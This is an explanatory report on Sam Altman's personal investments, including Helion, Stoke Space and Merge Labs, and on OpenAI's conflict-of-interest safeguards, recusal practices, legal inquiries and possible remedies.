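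Two physicists published doubts about this in 2026, which Neuhauser (2026) describes in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Timothée Nicolas concluded that a reactor like Polaris, Helion's current prototype, probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude," but acknowledged that he is pessimistic about electricity from any company's fusion reactor. Karl Lackner questioned whether the charged fuel particles can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replied that it can recover energy before the fuel cools, and far more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Polaris could settle much of the argument by producing more electricity than it uses.

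Helion originally said that its prototype, Polaris, might produce net electricity as early as 2024. It has since changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion," explaining that the term "net electricity" had caused confusion. The new goal is much easier to meet, because it requires only that some of the fusion energy become electricity, even if the machine consumes more than it makes. Polaris has used fusion fuel and reached temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius, but it has taken longer than Helion promised investors.

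Helion has also become vaguer about the timetable for Orion, the commercial plant it is building in Malaga, Washington. It used to predict that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now says the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, and an executive, Jackie Siebens, said in the summer of 2026 that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. That may not break the contract with Microsoft, which Siebens said requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. The contract sets a target of 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026), so full power in 2029 could still be on schedule. Even then, Helion would have 50 megawatts shortly before the date by which Axios's source expected OpenAI to receive 5,000 megawatts.

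After OpenAI declined to take part, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, but in June 2026 it raised $465 million at $15.5 billion. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* that the company added $35 million in September, bringing the round to $500 million, half of what it had first sought. In October, Helion signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $175 million towards semiconductors and power equipment. In return the government would receive a non-voting minority stake, which Helion values at the June share price. The two sides still have to sign a final agreement.

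### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

The Journal reported that in the summer of 2025 Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take a controlling stake in Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Kent, Washington, to build data centres in space. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office, a connection that had not previously been reported.

A purchase could have turned a private holding that is hard to sell into cash, at a price OpenAI would have helped to set. Altman made the approach himself, so any later recusal would have come after he had picked the target. He also cast doubt on the business case in February 2026, when he called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, surprising some people involved in the negotiations. After the Journal started asking questions, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. It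 isn't clear whether the talks had ended before the Journal's questions or because of them. The size of Hydrazine's stake is also unknown, so the Helion calculation can't be repeated here.

OpenAI did invest in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. Merge is developing devices that connect the brain to computers, in competition with Musk's Neuralink. It raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). An unnamed source cited in *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* said OpenAI had made the largest single investment in the round, which valued Merge at $850 million. The two companies also agreed to work together on AI models for Merge's research.

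OpenAI's investment in Merge seems to pose a much less serious financial conflict than Helion, although it looks worse on its face because Altman helped to create the company. He sits on Merge's board but holds no equity in it, the Journal reported, so a high price would not make him richer. He does have an interest in Merge's success and in his reputation as a founder. He also owes Merge a duty as a director, while OpenAI is both its investor and its research partner. Two months later he left Helion's board to avoid that kind of double role.

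OpenAI has not made clear who approved its investment in Merge Labs. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), it disclosed that Altman was a co-founder "in a personal capacity," but did not name anyone who had negotiated or authorised the deal, or mention a recusal. It disclosed more about its Reddit partnership in 2024, when it named the executive in charge and said that its independent directors had approved the deal. The same directors may also have approved the Merge investment, but OpenAI did not say so in its announcement.

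## OpenAI's safeguards, the outside inquiries and the possible remedies

OpenAI says in Altman's defence that he tells the board what he owns, steps out of decisions in which he has an interest, and holds no OpenAI shares that would tempt him to put profit before the mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, made the first two points in court in May 2026. He called Altman "transparent" and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

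Altman himself now puts less weight on the third point. In an interview published in October 2026, he called taking no equity a mistake and "this big trust-destroying thing" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI through an old Y Combinator investment. Having no shares removes one temptation, such as releasing a model too early to lift the share price, but it has no effect on his interest in a supplier of which he owns a third.

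### The policy and the audit committee

The directors who fired Altman in 2023 complained that they knew too little about his investments. In March 2024 their successors announced that they had strengthened the conflict of interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines, opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created more board committees. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what the old policy required or what had changed. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the new board had also set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The details of these safeguards were never made public, according to Business Today (2026).

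Outsiders don't know whether Altman must list all his holdings or only those in companies that deal with OpenAI, or whether the policy covers investments made through a family office, which is how he holds his stake in Stoke Space. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the audit committee has ever blocked a deal. If the committee stopped the $500 million investment in Helion, saying so would be the best evidence OpenAI could offer that its safeguards work.

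In 2024, two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, had already asked Altman in a letter about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers and safeguards against conflicts of interest. They wanted the information to help them judge whether the federal government should intervene.

### What recusal leaves open

Altman testified that his recusal from the Helion dealings covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." Much of the work on a deal happens earlier, when someone decides what OpenAI needs and suggests a supplier, and employees then study the supplier and negotiate with it. By the time the directors vote, they are usually accepting or rejecting a single worked-out proposal.

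Altman, who was Helion's chairman, was the first to make the case for the company to OpenAI's board. He told the court that he had asked the board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it being a good deal, Reuters reported. When the two companies signed their first agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it, which met his definition of proper recusal.

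A chief executive can properly recommend a company he knows well if the directors know about his stake and can discount his enthusiasm. OpenAI's directors could have known about Altman's stake in Helion, because his $375 million investment had been public since 2021. The harder problem is that recusing himself from one contract still leaves him free to set OpenAI's strategy. Altman spends much of his time on energy and computing. If he concludes that OpenAI will need tens of gigawatts and that fusion is a realistic way to get them, OpenAI would have few companies to choose from, so the decision could favor Helion even if he never mentions it.

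As with Retro, employees still know what Altman owns when he recuses himself, and some avoided the Slack channel about the Helion investment. They might speak more freely if they reported to the audit committee on such deals, but OpenAI has not said whether they report to it.

### Who decides when Altman steps out

Altman's finances are connected to those of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and an obvious person to take over when Altman recuses himself. The House Oversight Committee, citing Reuters' coverage of the trial, wrote in a letter that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The letter does not include the size of these interests.

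Brockman's OpenAI shares, however, give him a reason to oppose overpaying suppliers. They are worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5 per cent of a company valued at roughly $850 billion. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 million, he would lose about $35,000, so he would come out ahead only if he owned more than 3.5 per cent of the supplier. But a contract that costs OpenAI nothing could raise the valuation of a start-up like Helion by billions, so even a small holding could gain a lot with no offsetting loss.

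Taylor also has an outside company. In February 2024 he launched Sierra, which builds AI chatbots for businesses, and promised to recuse himself whenever its interests might overlap with OpenAI's. He told Fortune (2024) that his job at OpenAI "is really not around day-to-day operations but governance." That makes recusal more practical for him than for Altman, whose daily work includes finding energy, which Helion hopes to sell.

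Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI lab Inflection, went further than either of them by giving up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the perception of a conflict with other AI start-ups he was involved in. A part-time director can leave far more easily than a chief executive, but Altman has kept his Helion shares as well as his job.

Independent directors are the main check that remains. California's conditions for the 2025 restructuring require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board judge whether a director has a compromising relationship or interest. The same people can also sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company it is supposed to control. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Delaware required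 the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Two directors can raise an objection, but they would need support from others to win a vote.

### The Musk trial

Musk's lawsuit put Altman's investments before a jury, but the jury never ruled on them. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. Fortune (2026) reported that after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The limit was three years. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions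 about timing, according to The Decoder (2026).

The verdict neither clears Altman of self-dealing nor supports the charge. Even a win for Musk might have left that question open, because his case was mainly about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and a jury could have decided that without considering whether Helion's price was fair. The trial mattered more for the evidence it made public, especially the list of Altman's holdings and his sworn account of what recusal meant.

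Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but his chances look poor. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, and the law professor Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that such findings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance." No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December 2026.

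### Congress and the state attorneys general

The House committee's inquiry extends beyond OpenAI. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote that it was investigating whether nonprofits' money goes into start-ups to inflate their valuations, possibly benefiting the nonprofits' own executives. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May 2026, a briefing by a legal officer and all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and the conflict policies. His letter does not ask for Altman's testimony, although some reports said he had demanded it.

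The documents could fill most of the gaps in what outsiders know about the safeguards. The committee's theory does not fit the known deals well. An OpenAI investment in Helion would have been a clear example, but OpenAI rejected it. OpenAI did invest in Merge Labs, but Altman holds no equity in that company. The committee has not announced any findings.

On 12 May ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They argued that stock indexes would quickly add a company of OpenAI's size, so state pension funds and ordinary savers would own its shares automatically and bear the losses from any self-dealing. The SEC declined to comment.

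California may matter more, because its attorney general enforces the conditions on the restructuring. Aguilar and Bracy report that his office confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request. They do not say what the investigation covers, so it may have nothing to do with Altman's investments.

### The stock-market filing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (AP, 2026). The filing is confidential, and related-party transactions and Altman's portfolio are likely to get closer scrutiny as it proceeds, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety and saying that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been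 pushed to 2027*. The delay also postpones the disclosures that a public filing would contain.

The Information reportedly found in the filing that 45 per cent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. This leaked figure shows very little about Altman's own companies, because accountants also count large shareholders as related parties, and much of the money went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing. *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, a sensational Chinese article from Wallstreetcn, brought the figure to a wider audience and called OpenAI Altman's personal cash machine.

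### What the law requires

US tax law allows a charity to do business with its insiders, but section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code penalises an insider who gets more from the charity than he gives in return. He owes 25 per cent of the excess in tax, and a further 200 per cent if he fails to correct it in time. The Treasury's regulations presume that a deal is fair if people without a conflict approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable deals and record their reasons at the time. An insider may answer their questions but must leave before they debate and vote.

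The law treats a company as an insider if insiders hold more than 35 per cent of its votes. Altman's stake in Helion, about 31 per cent, appears to fall below that threshold, although the law can still cover a deal that benefits him indirectly. It is also debatable whether the law covers contracts signed by OpenAI's business, because the Foundation owns only 26 per cent of the business's shares but chooses nearly all its directors.

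Delaware's company law takes a similar approach. Section 144 of its General Corporation Law shields a deal with an interested officer if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it in good faith, or if the deal is fair to the company. Both sets of rules focus on how a deal is approved, and neither stops an executive from proposing a deal with his own company. Altman therefore had some basis for calling his part in the Reddit talks a "standard corporate recusal."

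A listed company has to disclose more than a private one. Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires it to disclose any deal above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, including the value of that interest, and to describe how it reviews such deals. A prospectus generally has to cover these deals for three financial years. The stock exchanges also require the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review them.

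These rules would probably force OpenAI to describe its agreements with Helion and at least part of its unpublished policy. They have a large gap, however, because they do not treat an executive as having a material interest if the executive owns less than 10 per cent of the other company and has no role there beyond a board seat. Altman held 7.6 per cent of Reddit in June 2024, so OpenAI might not have to list the clearest case of a large payment to a company he partly owned. His stakes in Stripe and Cerebras are far smaller. A prospectus could also omit the $500 million Helion investment that OpenAI turned down, because the rule covers only deals that happened or are still proposed.

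Aguilar and Bracy write that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations. Their coalition has asked the agency to require OpenAI to fully disclose its governance risks.

### Energy holdings and the pace of AI

Altman's stake in Helion could in principle affect decisions about AI development as well as procurement. AI models need electricity to train and run, so building larger ones faster raises the expected demand for power, and a long slowdown lowers it. An executive who has a stake in a power company therefore has a reason to favour larger models over more efficient ones, or to oppose limits on their growth. A stake in a chip company creates the same incentive, although Altman's holding in Cerebras is too small to matter much.

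The incentive is weaker than it looks because Helion is still years from selling electricity on a large scale. If OpenAI grows very quickly before then, it will have to sign long contracts with other suppliers, which could reduce later demand for fusion. Helion might benefit more from decades of steady AI growth than from rapid growth now.

No public evidence shows that Altman's investments have changed how fast OpenAI develops AI. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed his dismissal, concluded that concerns about the pace of development did not cause it. In 2026 he cited safety when he postponed the listing, and said OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Those statements are weak evidence of restraint, since neither commits OpenAI to slower research. But any added pressure from his investment in Helion would be hard to detect, because competition with other labs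 and investors' expectations already give OpenAI strong reasons to hurry.

One condition of the restructuring offers some protection by requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of 20 concessions to California and Delaware. The company's articles of incorporation don't define "safety and security decisions", but the duty should cover delaying a dangerous model and probably doesn't cover an order for electricity.

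### The possible remedies

The main remedies differ in how early in a deal they take effect and in what OpenAI or Altman would have to give up.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Outsiders could check the terms and who took part | The private interest remains, and suppliers may object to publishing prices |
| Wider recusal | Altman could not propose or vouch for his own companies | Employees would still know what he owns |
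| Independent approval and valuation | Someone without a stake would test the price | It takes time, and companies without sales are hard to value |
| A ban on deals with executives' companies | OpenAI could not enrich Altman through a contract | OpenAI might lose its best supplier |
| Divestment | The private interest ends | Private shares are hard to sell, and he keeps his past gains |
| A blind trust | Someone else decides when to sell | Altman would still know what he had put in |
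| Pay in OpenAI equity | Altman would share OpenAI's losses | He would have a direct interest in profit |

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, and it would have helped with the Reddit deal, where OpenAI's announcement left out Altman's part in the talks. A useful rule would require OpenAI to state who proposed a deal, who negotiated it and what alternatives it considered. OpenAI could do that without publishing prices.

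Independent valuation works best for products with a market price. An appraiser could have quickly compared OpenAI's data contract with Reddit to Google's. For Helion, an honest appraiser might have accepted a wide range of values, because the company's value depends on whether fusion works. Even so, an outside opinion would have given OpenAI's staff some support in questioning the price.

Banning OpenAI from dealing with any company in which Altman has a stake would be excessive, because he has stakes in hundreds of start-ups and some of those stakes are trivial. A ban that applied only above some threshold would be more sensible. A 10 per cent threshold would have covered Helion and Humane but missed Reddit, so the dollar value of the holding should count as well as the percentage.

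The choice is harder for Helion. Wider recusal would have to keep Altman out of decisions about fusion, and perhaps about long-term electricity supply in general, which is a large part of his job. Divestment would solve that problem, but a buyer for nearly a third of a private company would demand a discount, and a sale by Helion's best-known backer could alarm other investors. If he has pledged his Helion shares to JPMorgan as collateral, the bank may also have a say in a sale. A blind trust wouldn't help much. The trustee is meant to replace the original investments without telling the owner, but Altman would know the trust still held Helion shares until the trustee found a buyer.

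Giving Altman OpenAI shares would barely reduce the Helion conflict, though the idea has some appeal now that he regrets having none. If he received 1 per cent of OpenAI, worth about $8.5 billion, and OpenAI then overpaid Helion by $1 million, he would lose about $10,000 through his OpenAI shares and gain about $310,000 through his Helion shares. The loss and gain would cancel out only if he owned about 31 per cent of OpenAI, matching his share of Helion. That stake would be worth more than $260 billion.

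The shares would also create a new conflict between Altman's finances and OpenAI's mission. According to Dina, Altman has said that the mission will take priority if it ever conflicts with investors' returns. But if he owned 1 per cent of the company, a 10 per cent fall in its share price would cost him $850 million.
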